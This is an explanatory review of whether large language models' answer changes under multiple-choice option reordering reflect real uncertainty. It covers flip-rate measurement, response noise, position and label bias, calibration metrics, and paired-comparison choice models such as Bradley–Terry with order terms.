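# Does inconsistency under answer reordering measure a language model's real uncertainty?

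## The reordering test and what it might measure

Researchers often study large language models with multiple-choice questions, and the order of the options can change a model's answer. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) gives an example from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 answered "hen house" to a question from CommonsenseQA, a collection of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. When the researchers rearranged the options in positions A, C and E and changed nothing else, GPT-4 answered "outside of bedroom window", which was wrong.

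GPT-4 may have been uncertain about the hen house all along, and the new order exposed that. Or it may favor certain positions in a list, in which case the example has little to do with the model's knowledge. The difference matters in practice because asking a question again in a new order requires no answer key and no access to a model's internals. If the changes did track uncertainty, anyone could measure it easily.

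### How the test works

A reordering test asks a question again with the same options in a different order, then matches the answers by content. Matching them by letter would give meaningless results, because reordering changes which option each letter refers to. Suppose the options are X, Y and Z, and a model always chooses X. It answers A when the order is XYZ, C when it is YZX, and B when it is ZXY. A model that answers A all three times has chosen three different options. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, call a count of letter changes uninformative for this reason, and map each letter back to its option before counting anything.

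The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model changes its chosen option when the options are reordered. The three orders above are the cyclic rotations of three options. K options have K rotations, which together put each option in each position once. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested models on all the rotations of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%, Qwen 2.5 7B on 31% and Llama 3.1 8B on 55%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the same four models flipped on 6%, 8%, 14% and 30%, respectively.

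A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many orders were tested. A question counts as flipped if its answer changes under any order, so testing another order can add flips but not remove them. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports a mean flip rate of 47.2% for eight open-weight models across all 24 orders of four options, against 37.7% across the four rotations alone. About one in ten questions that kept the same answer across the rotations flipped under another balanced set of four orders.

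Testing only two orders gives a poor estimate of how often a model changes its answer. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, computed flip rates over every possible order for ten small models on 17 tasks, then checked how well rates from fewer orders predicted them. The cyclic rotations accounted for 95% of the variation in the full rate, and a random pair of orders for 48%. Comparing flip rates between papers can therefore be misleading. In the audit by Paruchuri and colleagues, which used six orders, ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 changed their choice of option on 9%, 11% and 13% of questions. Some of those questions had ten options, so these figures can't be combined with the MMLU ones above to rank models.

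Average accuracy can stay the same even when a model's answers change with the order of the options. Suppose three questions each have options X, Y and Z, and the correct answers are X, Y and Z respectively. Model P always picks the option listed first, and model Q always picks X. If all three questions list the options in the same order, both models get one question right whatever that order is, but only P's answers change when a different option is listed first.

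| Order of options | P picks | P is right on | Q picks | Q is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | X, X, X | question 1 | X, X, X | question 1 |
| Y, Z, X | Y, Y, Y | question 2 | X, X, X | question 1 |
| Z, X, Y | Z, Z, Z | question 3 | X, X, X | question 1 |

Both models answer one in three questions correctly under every order, but P has a flip rate of 100% and Q has a flip rate of zero. Q also shows that a model can give the same wrong answer under every order.

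Accuracy limits how often a model can flip. Ok and colleagues derive that the flip rate over K rotations cannot exceed K × (1 − accuracy), because a model that changes its answer to a question must be wrong in at least one rotation. A model that averages 95% over four rotations can therefore flip on at most 20% of questions. Some of the apparent stability of strong models follows from their accuracy alone.

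### Four possible sources of a flip

**Epistemic uncertainty** comes from a lack of knowledge, so learning more would reduce it. A model that never learned the boiling point of an obscure compound has little basis for choosing among four temperatures, and reordering them may be enough to change its answer.

**Indifference** means having no preference between the options, and a model can be indifferent even if it knows everything relevant about them. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had models choose between pairs of items, such as names, in both orders. If a model likes two names equally, no further fact about the names would settle the choice. Questions with an answer key can come close to this. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering changed GPT-4's answer to a question about what most retail items are even when on sale, where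 a shopper could defend either of the leading options, "overpriced" and "expensive". *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model built to pick among options without generating text, notes that the flip rate has a floor above zero on ambiguous questions like this.

**Response noise** is variation in the model's choice when the same prompt is repeated. Many systems draw their words at random from a set of likely ones, but the system running the model also adds noise. *Exact on Paper* (2026) sent a server the same prompts in a different order. Between 0.3% and 0.4% of MMLU answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as did about 6% of answers on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Software whose arithmetic does not depend on which requests the server processes together removed the effect.

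A model's answer can change between calls even when the order of the options stays the same, which makes the effect of reordering hard to isolate. Ok and colleagues measured this variation by giving MMLU questions to three closed OpenAI models, repeating one order as well as changing it, and comparing answers from pairs of calls. GPT-5.6 Terra gave different answers on 6.2% of questions when the order stayed the same and 6.7% when it changed. GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 1.7% and 1.6%, respectively. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers detectably more often under reordering, on 21.0% of questions compared with 16.8%. Terra's flip rate over four rotations was 11.6%, but these results suggest that reordering may have caused little of it.

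Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) report in *Consider, Then Choose* that the same GPT-6 Luna gives identical answers when a request is repeated, while a single shuffle of the options changed 13.2% of its answers on average across five datasets. Their result probably conflicts with that of Ok and colleagues because they used the probabilities the model returned for the options, while Ok and colleagues used a one-letter reply. Either way, a reordering test needs a control that keeps the order fixed. Paruchuri and colleagues ran one on two Gemini models by asking each question six times in its original order and subtracting the resulting flip rate from the flip rate under reordering. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, between 51% and 75% of the flip rate under reordering remained after the subtraction.

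**Position bias** is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and **label bias** is a tendency to choose it because of its letter or other marker. Model P in the table has either pure position bias or pure label bias toward A, and the table cannot distinguish the two. Real experiments run into the same problem. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answers to each of four positions in turn and found that some models avoided D. Because D was always last, they may have avoided either the letter or the position. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) tried to separate the two biases by replacing A to D with rare symbols and shuffling only the symbols or only the option texts.

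### What "real uncertainty" could mean

The flip rate can measure a model's "real uncertainty" only if that term refers to something, and researchers mean at least three different things by it.

The most literal candidate for a model's real uncertainty is the set of probabilities it assigns to the options. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or symbol, so an experimenter can read off the values for A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to one. If flips reflect this uncertainty, they should occur mostly where the two leading options have similar probabilities. When Ok and colleagues compared a flipping question with a stable one, the flipping question had the smaller gap about 85% of the time, in the median over their pairings of model and benchmark. However, the probabilities are computed for one particular order of the options, so they already include any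 position bias.

A second meaning concerns how often a model is right at a given level of confidence. Testing this requires an answer key and a confidence score for each answer. This meaning doesn't apply to a choice between two equally pleasant names, because neither choice can be correct.

The third is an internal belief that exists before any list appears. Huang and colleagues approximate it by showing the model one option at a time and asking whether it is the answer. They take the odds of "yes" against "no" for each option and rescale these to sum to one, so that two options with odds of 9 and 1 get 90% and 10%. The order of the options doesn't affect this calculation, so the test is whether answers change more often under reordering when this certainty is lower. With 20 options and the open model Qwen3-8B, one shuffle changed more than a third of the answers when the leading option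 had less than 80%, and 7% when it had at least 99.9%. Over the same range, the model's confidence when it saw the full list rose only from 93% to 99.5%, so someone reading the usual probabilities would have missed most of the difference.

That is good evidence for some link with uncertainty, but judging options one by one works poorly for options such as "all of the above", which make no sense alone. Hanna and Feng tried a similar method, scoring each option separately from 0 to 100, and on 78 MMLU questions with such options it did 12 to 23 percentage points worse than ordinary answering. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, or probes, on the internal activations of forecasting models to predict whether an answer was correct. The probes' estimates matched actual accuracy much better than the models' stated confidence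 did.

Whether a model has beliefs of this kind remains open. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence: asking for a number, counting how often repeated answers agree, and reading output probabilities. They argue that even if models have degrees of belief, these techniques may not track them. A reordering test is similar to the second technique, so the same doubt applies to it.

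### Calibration and AUROC

Two measures of confidence recur throughout the literature, and they answer different questions. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct: of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

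ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Zero is perfect.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

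Suppose a model answers ten questions. It has 90% confidence in five answers, of which four are right, and 60% confidence in the other five, of which two are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points in the first bin and 20 in the second, and the bins are the same size, so the ECE is 0.15. AUROC compares each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

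If the model instead reported 60% confidence every time, its ECE would drop to zero because six of its ten answers are right, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5 because its confidence would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) also warns that ECE can miss this failure. Conversely, if the model divided its original confidences by ten, AUROC would stay at 0.71 while ECE rose to about 0.53.

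Agreement across orders can also serve as a confidence score, though not necessarily as the probability that an answer is right. With four rotations, the most popular option can only get 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the votes. An answer with three votes out of four might well be less reliable than one with all four, but that doesn't mean it is right 75% of the time. For this reason, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates agreement between repeated answers by AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

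### The rival answers

Some people take flips as a sign of uncertainty because a model that knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears among the options. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024) treats the size of the order effect as a possible clue to how hard a question is. The order-free scores from Qwen3-8B support the link between flips and uncertainty, since the model flipped most on the questions where it was least certain.

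Another view is that the flip rate measures bias. Suppose a model with no noise and no position or label bias gives X 52% and Y 48% in every order. It is about as unsure as it could be between two options, but it never flips because X always has the higher probability. Without noise, its answer could change only if the order affected those probabilities. *When Benchmarks are Targets*, for example, treats order effects as a defect in the model that distorts its score.

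Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed that flips require both uncertainty among the top few options and a position bias that decides between them. *CMMU* (2024), a Chinese benchmark of questions with images, uses a similar idea. It credits a model with knowing an answer only if the model is right in every rotation, because its designers expected position bias to show when a model guesses. This account fits the 52–48 case, where a slight bias towards the first position would be enough to cause a flip. The same bias would not change the answer at 99 to 1.

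A changed answer after reordering need not reflect both uncertainty and position bias. Noise can flip a nearly tied answer without any bias, and a strong enough bias can flip an answer about which the model has little uncertainty. Two models with equal knowledge can therefore have very different flip rates. Comparing questions within a single model avoids differences between models, but the bias may still vary, since Pezeshkpour and Hruschka thought the favoured position changed from question to question.

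## What the Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and Luce models can separate

Psychologists and statisticians dealt with order effects long before language models existed. People who compare two stimuli often favor the one in a particular position, and in chess the player with the white pieces has an advantage. Choice models treat each answer as the result of a hidden preference, some noise and, in later versions, an effect of order. Before collecting any data, one can use such a model to work out which of these quantities could be estimated from the answers.

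### Three models of choice

In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. People contradict themselves when they compare the same two specimens repeatedly, and he used this to build a scale. He supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression on each occasion, and that the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. The impressions follow a normal distribution around a typical value, and Thurstone called their spread the discriminal dispersion. Let X and Y have typical values S_X and S_Y, dispersions s_X and s_Y, and a correlation r between their fluctuations. Then

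S_X − S_Y = z × √(s_X² + s_Y² − 2 r s_X s_Y)

Here z is the point on the normal curve that matches how often the person prefers X, so 84% gives z = 1. If the dispersions are equal and the fluctuations are unrelated, the typical impressions of the two options are 1.41 dispersions apart when the person prefers X 84% of the time.

Bradley and Terry published a simpler model in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs* (1952). Each option has a positive strength π, and the probability of choosing X over Y is X's share of the two strengths:

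P(X over Y) = π_X / (π_X + π_Y) = σ(Δ)

Here Δ = ln π_X − ln π_Y is the latent difference, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Δ is therefore the log-odds of choosing X over Y. A chooser that picks X three times as often as Y has a Δ of ln 3, or about 1.1.

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes both the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models as a curve applied to the difference between two strengths. The curve is normal in Thurstone's model and logistic in Bradley and Terry's. In one of the review's examples, 303 students in Vienna chose between pairs of universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. Fitting Thurstone's model to all 15 pairs gives London a strength of 0.982 and Paris 0.561, which implies a 66% chance that a student picks London over Paris.

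Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) covers lists of any length. In its model, the probability of choosing an option is that option's strength divided by the total strength of everything on the list, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry formula. This implies that the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on the other options on the list, a strong assumption known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a language model picks "expensive" four times as often as "discounted". Under Luce's rule, adding "overpriced" to the list should leave that ratio at four. The ratio would probably fall, though, because "overpriced" is a near-synonym of "expensive" and would take proportionally more choices from it than from "discounted".

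A language model's output probabilities have Luce's form, because the model computes a score for each possible next word and makes the probabilities proportional to e raised to that score. Leaving option D out of this calculation doesn't change the ratio of A's probability to B's, but deleting D from the question might, because changing the prompt can change the scores for A and B.

*Leading the Field* (Evans, Rivest and Stark, 2018) shows that noise alone can create a favorite among three or more options. If the options have the same typical value but different amounts of independent normal noise, any two of them split the choices evenly, but the noisiest is the most likely to win when all compete at once. For example, if one option has three times the noise of each of two others, the paper's formula gives it about 43% of the choices and the others about 29% each. A model can therefore choose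 one answer to a four-option question most often without preferring it to any of the others in a pair.

A good fit is also weak evidence about mechanism. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several derivations of the same formula, including one that selects it as the simplest model under plausible constraints. A language model's choices could fit the formula perfectly even if nothing inside the model resembles a strength.

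### Preference and noise

None of these models can measure preference separately from noise. If Δ is the strength of the preference for X and s is the scale of the noise, the probability of choosing X depends only on Δ/s. In the logistic model, a chooser with Δ = 1 and s = 1 picks X 73% of the time, and so does one with Δ = 2 and s = 2. Thurstone dealt with this by using the dispersion of one specimen as the unit of measurement.

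In a language model, part of the noise has a known size. It is set by the sampling temperature, a number that divides every score before the scores become probabilities. Doubling the temperature affects choices the same way as halving every Δ. An experimenter who knows the temperature can correct for it, but the units of the scores remain arbitrary. Training that doubled every score would make the model look twice as decided without changing how it ranks the options.

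A single two-option question gives only the ratio of preference to noise, which limits what inconsistency can show about uncertainty. A model that picks X 60% of the time may have a slight preference and little noise, or a larger preference and a lot of noise. Comparing several items can help somewhat. When Thurstone allowed each specimen its own dispersion and assumed unrelated fluctuations, four specimens gave six pairs and six unknowns, just enough to estimate how noisy each specimen was relative to the others.

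These models also estimate Δ from the proportion of times a language model picks each answer. If it picks X every time, the best-fitting Δ is infinite. Using output probabilities, where they are available, avoids this problem. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had language models compare pairs of political texts, for example to find the more negative campaign advertisement, and recorded the probabilities of the two possible answers instead of sampling many answers.

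### Adding an order term

In 1977 Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to include the effect of order. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, uses their version for chess, where it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for the player with the white pieces. For a question with two options, the order term b does the same for whichever option comes first:

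P(X when X is first) = σ(Δ + b)

P(X when X is second) = σ(Δ − b)

A positive b favors the first position, and a negative b favors the second. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, the first option is also labeled A, so b includes label bias as well as position bias.

A strong position bias makes a model look more consistent when a question is repeated in the same order and less consistent when the order changes. If Δ = 0.5 and separate answers are independent, two answers disagree 47% of the time without an order term, whether or not the order changes. With an order term of b = 2, two answers in opposite orders disagree 77% of the time, but two in the same order disagree only 22% of the time on average. Paruchuri and colleagues subtracted one rate from the other for two Gemini models. The difference shows that order matters, but it depends on Δ as well as on position bias.

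### Two ways to average

The two probabilities have log-odds Δ + b and Δ − b, so the average of the log-odds is Δ and half their difference is b. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the log-odds does not generally give Δ, because the logistic curve flattens near zero and one.

| Δ | b | P(X) when first | P(X) when second | Average of the two | P(X) without the order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
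| 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

In the first row the log-odds are 2.5 and −1.5, which average to 0.5. In the second they are 6 and −2, which average to 2, so the second preference is four times as strong on the log-odds scale. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.55 and 0.56, which makes the chooser look almost undecided in both cases, because the second row also has a larger bias.

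Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a paper on language models as judges of other models' answers, prove that this is general. Whenever b and Δ are both nonzero, the average probability is closer to one half than σ(Δ) is. They also give the exact amount of shrinkage:

average − ½ = (σ(Δ) − ½) × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²), with u = tanh(Δ/2) and t = tanh(b/2)

In the first row of the table the average keeps 44% of the distance from one half, and in the second only 15%.

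The averaged probability is above one half exactly when Δ is positive, so it still identifies the preferred option. If b is the same for every pair, it also ranks the pairs correctly by strength of preference. The ranking fails across models or questions with different biases, which a measure of uncertainty has to be able to compare. The entropy of averaged answers, a common uncertainty score, has the same problem.

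The averages don't add up like differences in strength either. Suppose b = 2, and X is stronger than Y by 1 and Y is stronger than Z by 1, so that X is stronger than Z by 2. Converting the averaged probabilities back to log-odds gives 0.45 for X against Y, 0.45 for Y against Z, and 1.05 for X against Z, which is more than the sum of the first two. Cai and colleagues show that no set of Bradley–Terry strengths can normally reproduce such averages exactly, although the error may be small when the bias is small.

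The averaged probability is still the right number for some purposes. It is the chance that the model picks X when a coin toss decides the order, and someone who plans to use the model that way may need nothing else. Licht and colleagues average probabilities over orders to cancel position bias in their measurements. But it would be a mistake to interpret the average as the strength of the model's preference.

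But averaging log-odds magnifies small measurement errors when probabilities are near zero or one. In the second row of the table, the probability with X first is 0.9975 before rounding. If an experimenter measured it as 0.999, the estimate of Δ would rise from 2 to 2.45. If they estimated it from 20 answers and all 20 were X, the estimate of Δ would be infinite.

### When the data can separate bias from preference

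Suppose X always comes first when a model compares X and Y, and the model chooses X 73% of the time. The log-odds are about 1, so the preference for X (Δ) and the bias toward the first option (b) add up to about 1. The model may prefer X and have no position bias, or it may have no preference and a bias toward the first option. More answers in the same order would only measure the sum more precisely. Showing the pair in the other order also gives Δ − b, so both Δ and b can be calculated.

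Cai and colleagues give the exact condition for separating b from the strengths when a judge compares many items. The comparisons must link all the items, directly or through others, and must contain at least one closed loop in which the effects of order don't cancel. Going around a loop from item to item, we count +1 for each comparison in which the current item came before the next one and −1 for each in which it came after. The effects cancel only if the total is zero. The shortest loop in which they don't cancel is a pair compared in both orders, which has a total of 2.

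A longer loop of comparisons can also isolate the bias b, even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and X with Z, always in alphabetical order. Each log-odds is the difference in strength between the two items plus b. Adding the first two log-odds and subtracting the third cancels the strengths and leaves b. This assumes that differences in strength add up across pairs, so a judge whose preferences go in a circle would produce a false estimate of bias.

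A large set of comparisons can also fail the test. If a study always lists a human-written text first and a machine-written one second, every loop alternates between the two groups and the count is always zero. A judge that prefers human writing would then give the same answers as a judge that prefers whichever text comes first, however many texts the study includes.

Swapping a small share of the comparisons may be enough in practice. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 language-model judges, each in both orders, then tested their method on data in which only 5% of the comparisons were swapped. Their model with an order term for each judge still predicted human choices about as well as before, while a model that ignored both order and the judges' identities did clearly worse.

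Separating b from Δ doesn't show that the order-term model is correct. One pair in two orders gives two probabilities, and the model has two unknowns, so it fits any result in which neither probability is 0 or 1. Only data from several pairs could show that the model is wrong, for example if the pairs needed different values of b.

### An undecided zone

The order-term model adds the same order effect to every comparison, even when the chooser has a clear preference. Psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, has a rival account in which people use a habit only when they can't tell two stimuli apart.

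*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) describes experiments in which a person sees two stimuli and reports which is stronger, such as which of two patterns has more contrast. Each stimulus produces a noisy impression, as in Thurstone's model. If the difference between the impressions is large enough in either direction, the person reports the stimulus that seemed stronger. If the difference falls between two boundaries, the person is undecided. If they have to answer anyway, they guess, and they may guess "first" more often than "second".

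If there is no noise, the boundaries are at −c and +c, and an undecided chooser always picks the first option, then the choice changes with the order only when Δ is between −c and c. Without noise, the order-term model picks X in first position if Δ + b is positive and in second position if Δ − b is positive. For a positive b, these choices disagree only when Δ is between −b and b. Both models therefore predict a flip when |Δ| is below a threshold, and differ only in whether the threshold is called c or b.

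Noise doesn't help to distinguish an order term from a rule of picking the first option when undecided. A chooser with this rule picks X in first position unless Y wins clearly, meaning that the noisy difference falls below −c. It picks X in second position only if the difference exceeds c. With logistic noise, these probabilities are σ(Δ + c) and σ(Δ − c), the order-term formulas with c in place of b. Even perfect knowledge of the output probabilities therefore couldn't distinguish the two accounts.

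They differ slightly if the habit is weaker. If c = 2 and an undecided chooser picks the first option 80% of the time, an order term fitted to each pair would be 0.99 for evenly matched options and about 0.66 for very unequal ones. Establishing that difference would take a lot of data. If undecided choosers picked each position half the time, order would have no systematic effect, and their indecision would look like ordinary response noise.

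The two accounts give a flip opposite meanings. If there is an undecided zone, the chooser flips because it has no clear preference, and the habit matters only because it has to answer. Some researchers interpret GPT-4o's tendency to answer A in both orders of certain preference questions this way. In the order-term model, position can override a real preference, as in the second row of the table above.

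García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana likewise conclude that when people must choose, a model with bias and no indecision can fit their answers almost as well as one with indecision. They also simulated 2,000 sets of answers from choosers whose true boundaries they knew, with 40 trials per order at each of 11 stimulus levels. The analysis recovered the boundaries fairly accurately when the simulated choosers could report being undecided, but estimated them very poorly when the choosers had to guess.

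*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compares a model that shifts the decision boundary with an indecision model, using 19 groups of human responses with significant decision biases. The boundary-shift model beat the full indecision model in all but one group, and beat a simplified version with symmetric boundaries in all 19. However, the comparison used the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, and the full indecision model has two more than the boundary-shift model. If both fit about equally well, the simpler one will usually win, so the result is weak evidence against an undecided zone.

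### Models with ties

Allowing the chooser to answer "equal" could distinguish the two accounts. The earliest of several models for such data use a threshold, which Glenn and David (1960) added to Thurstone's model and Rao and Kupper (1967) added to Bradley and Terry's. In the Vienna study, the threshold is 0.153, which implies that students would express no preference between two equally attractive universities about 12% of the time. Including the "no preference" answers in this way barely changed the universities' estimated strengths.

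Davidson (1970) took a different approach and gave the tie a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' strengths:

P(equal) = ν√(π_X π_Y) / (π_X + π_Y + ν√(π_X π_Y))

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Adding an "equal" answer lowers the probability of both options by the same proportion, so the odds between them don't change. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) extend the model to choices among more than two items. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, covers finer scales that run from strong preference for one option, through no preference, to strong preference for the other.

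How a model treats ties determines what it predicts for an order effect. Glickman presents a model by David (1988) that combines Davidson's ties with an order term. In that model, the log-odds between the two options are Δ + b or Δ − b, whatever the value of ν, so the order effect is undiminished among the answers that choose an option. In a model with a symmetric undecided zone, however, all the answers that depended on order become "equal".

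This example again uses Δ = 0.5, with b = 2 in the order-term model and c = 2 in the undecided-zone model. Both models predict that, in a forced choice, X is chosen 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second. The table shows each model's predictions when "equal" is also an option, with ν = 2 in the order-term model.

| Model | Position of X | Chooses X | Answers "equal" | Chooses Y |
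|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order term with Davidson's ties | First | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Order term with Davidson's ties | Second | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Undecided zone | First | 18% | 74% | 8% |
| Undecided zone | Second | 18% | 74% | 8% |

Real choosers may have both an order effect and a threshold for ties, and *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) includes both in one model. Without noise, such a chooser gives directly contradictory answers only if the order term is larger than the threshold. If it is smaller, reordering can still change a clear answer to "equal" or the reverse. Counting only reversals from X to Y would miss these changes, so an experiment should also check whether the "equal" answers change with the order. The full version of the indecision model allows something similar, because its two boundaries can be at different distances from zero.

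The test also assumes that the chooser answers "equal" when it is undecided. A language model might avoid that answer because it seldom appeared in training, or overuse it because it seems safe. Researchers have offered "equal" as an answer to language-model judges, and the results depend on how the judges use it. A second test could change the instructions. If a model is told to pick the second option whenever it can't decide, an undecided chooser's flips should reverse direction, while a fixed push toward the first position should largely remain.

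### When bias varies between questions

Fitting a single order term to all questions can be misleading even if the order-term model is right for each question. Suppose a language model has Δ = 0.5 on every question, but b = 2 on half of them and b = −2 on the other half. Across all the questions, it chooses X 55% of the time in either position. An analyst who fitted one order term would find b = 0 and conclude that the language model has no position bias, although order has a large effect on every question. The analyst would also estimate Δ as 0.21 instead of 0.5.

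This may be a realistic concern, since Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that the position GPT-4 favored changed from question to question. Giving each question its own b solves the problem in principle, but each question then has two unknowns and only two probabilities to estimate them from, which leaves no data to test the model. One compromise is to let b depend on something measurable, such as the subject of the question or the length of the options.

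Glickman does this for chess by letting both White's advantage and the chance of a draw depend on the players' average strength. In 19,453 games between players with similar ratings, draws became clearly more common as average rating rose, at least among the stronger players. The 11,802 games that someone won showed only a hint that White's advantage grew with the players' strength.

Without noise, a flip shows only that |Δ| is smaller than |b|. If b is the same for all questions, the questions that flip are those where the model's preference is weakest, but if b varies, some questions flip because the bias on them is unusually strong. For example, a question with Δ = 2 and b = 4 flips, while one with Δ = 1 and b = 0.5 doesn't, although the model's preference is weaker on the second.

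### Strength of preference and probability of being correct

Even a perfect estimate of Δ would not fully answer the question of uncertainty. A Δ of 2 means that a chooser free of position bias would pick X over Y 88% of the time, not that X has an 88% chance of being correct. A model that has learned a common misconception can have a large Δ in favor of the wrong answer.

Cai and colleagues found a similar gap in judgments of quality. Removing the order effects gave cleaner estimates of the language-model judges' preferences, but those preferences could still differ from human ones. Their method corrects for this with a separate set of human comparisons.

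Choices also reveal only differences between options. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical answers to every comparison even though one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. Similarly, Δ for a multiple-choice question can be the same whether a model scores both leading options as plausible or both as implausible.

A Δ of zero is just as ambiguous, since it can reflect either indifference or epistemic uncertainty.

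## Direct measurements of position and label bias

A system for answering questions from research papers, described in *PageRecall* (2026), favored D, the last of four options. Over 50 questions, it chose A, B, C and D 8, 8, 12 and 22 times, although the right answers were probably spread about evenly across the letters. On another set of questions, moving the option texts between the letters and taking a majority vote corrected two answers and made no right answers wrong. The letter D was always the last option, so it is unclear whether the vote countered position bias or label bias.

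### Changing the letters or the order alone

To tell the biases apart, an experimenter has to break the usual link between letters and positions. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, did this for six models on six benchmarks. They asked each question in its usual form and again in three altered forms, shown here for options X, Y and Z:

| What changes | Usual form | Altered form |
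|---|---|---|
| Letters only | A. X, B. Y, C. Z | C. X, B. Y, A. Z |
| Order only | A. X, B. Y, C. Z | C. Z, B. Y, A. X |
| Both | A. X, B. Y, C. Z | A. Z, B. Y, C. X |

If a model always picks the letter A, reassigning the letters without moving the options changes which option it chooses, but moving the options with their letters attached does not. The opposite is true of a model that always picks the first option. The ordinary reordering test changes each option's letter and position together, so both models choose inconsistently.

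Two versions of Meta's Llama 2 come close to these extremes on Winogrande, a benchmark with two options per question. The 7B version changed its choice on 4% of questions when only the letters changed and on 97% when only the order changed, so it had almost pure position bias. The corresponding rates for the 70B version were 96% and 20%, so it had almost pure label bias. The ordinary test could not have distinguished the two models, because both changed their choice on 100% of questions.

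The results on MMLU are less extreme. Each figure is a flip rate over two versions of the question.

| Model | Letters only | Order only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0% | 32.1% | 36.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.2% | 31.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.1% | 49.6% | 42.6% |

In 17 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 changed their answers more often when the order of the options changed than when the letters did. Llama 2 showed no consistent pattern. Its 70B version changed its answers less often when both order and letters changed than when only one did, which suggests that its two biases partly cancel in an ordinary test. However, changing only the order or only the letters produces a list whose letters run backwards, and that odd format may have caused some of the changed answers.

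An earlier study, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested 20 models, including GPT-3.5, and attributed most of the problem to label bias. The researchers computed each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points. Assigning the letters to positions at random barely changed it (5.1), but removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0.

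The two studies' results probably differ because they count different things. The standard deviation detects only a bias that is consistent across questions. If a model favored early options on half the questions and late options on the rest, its four shares could be equal even though its answers often changed when the options were reordered. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, which includes these changes. GPT-3.5 may therefore have had both a consistent bias toward certain letters and position effects that varied from question to question.

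Removing the letters also changes the task, so it is not a fully clean test. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of whole option texts, which usually lowered accuracy. The remaining bias was slight in Llama 13B but pronounced in Llama 30B and Falcon 40B, and it rose slightly on MMLU for two Llama 2 models. Similarly, *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing questions put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters.

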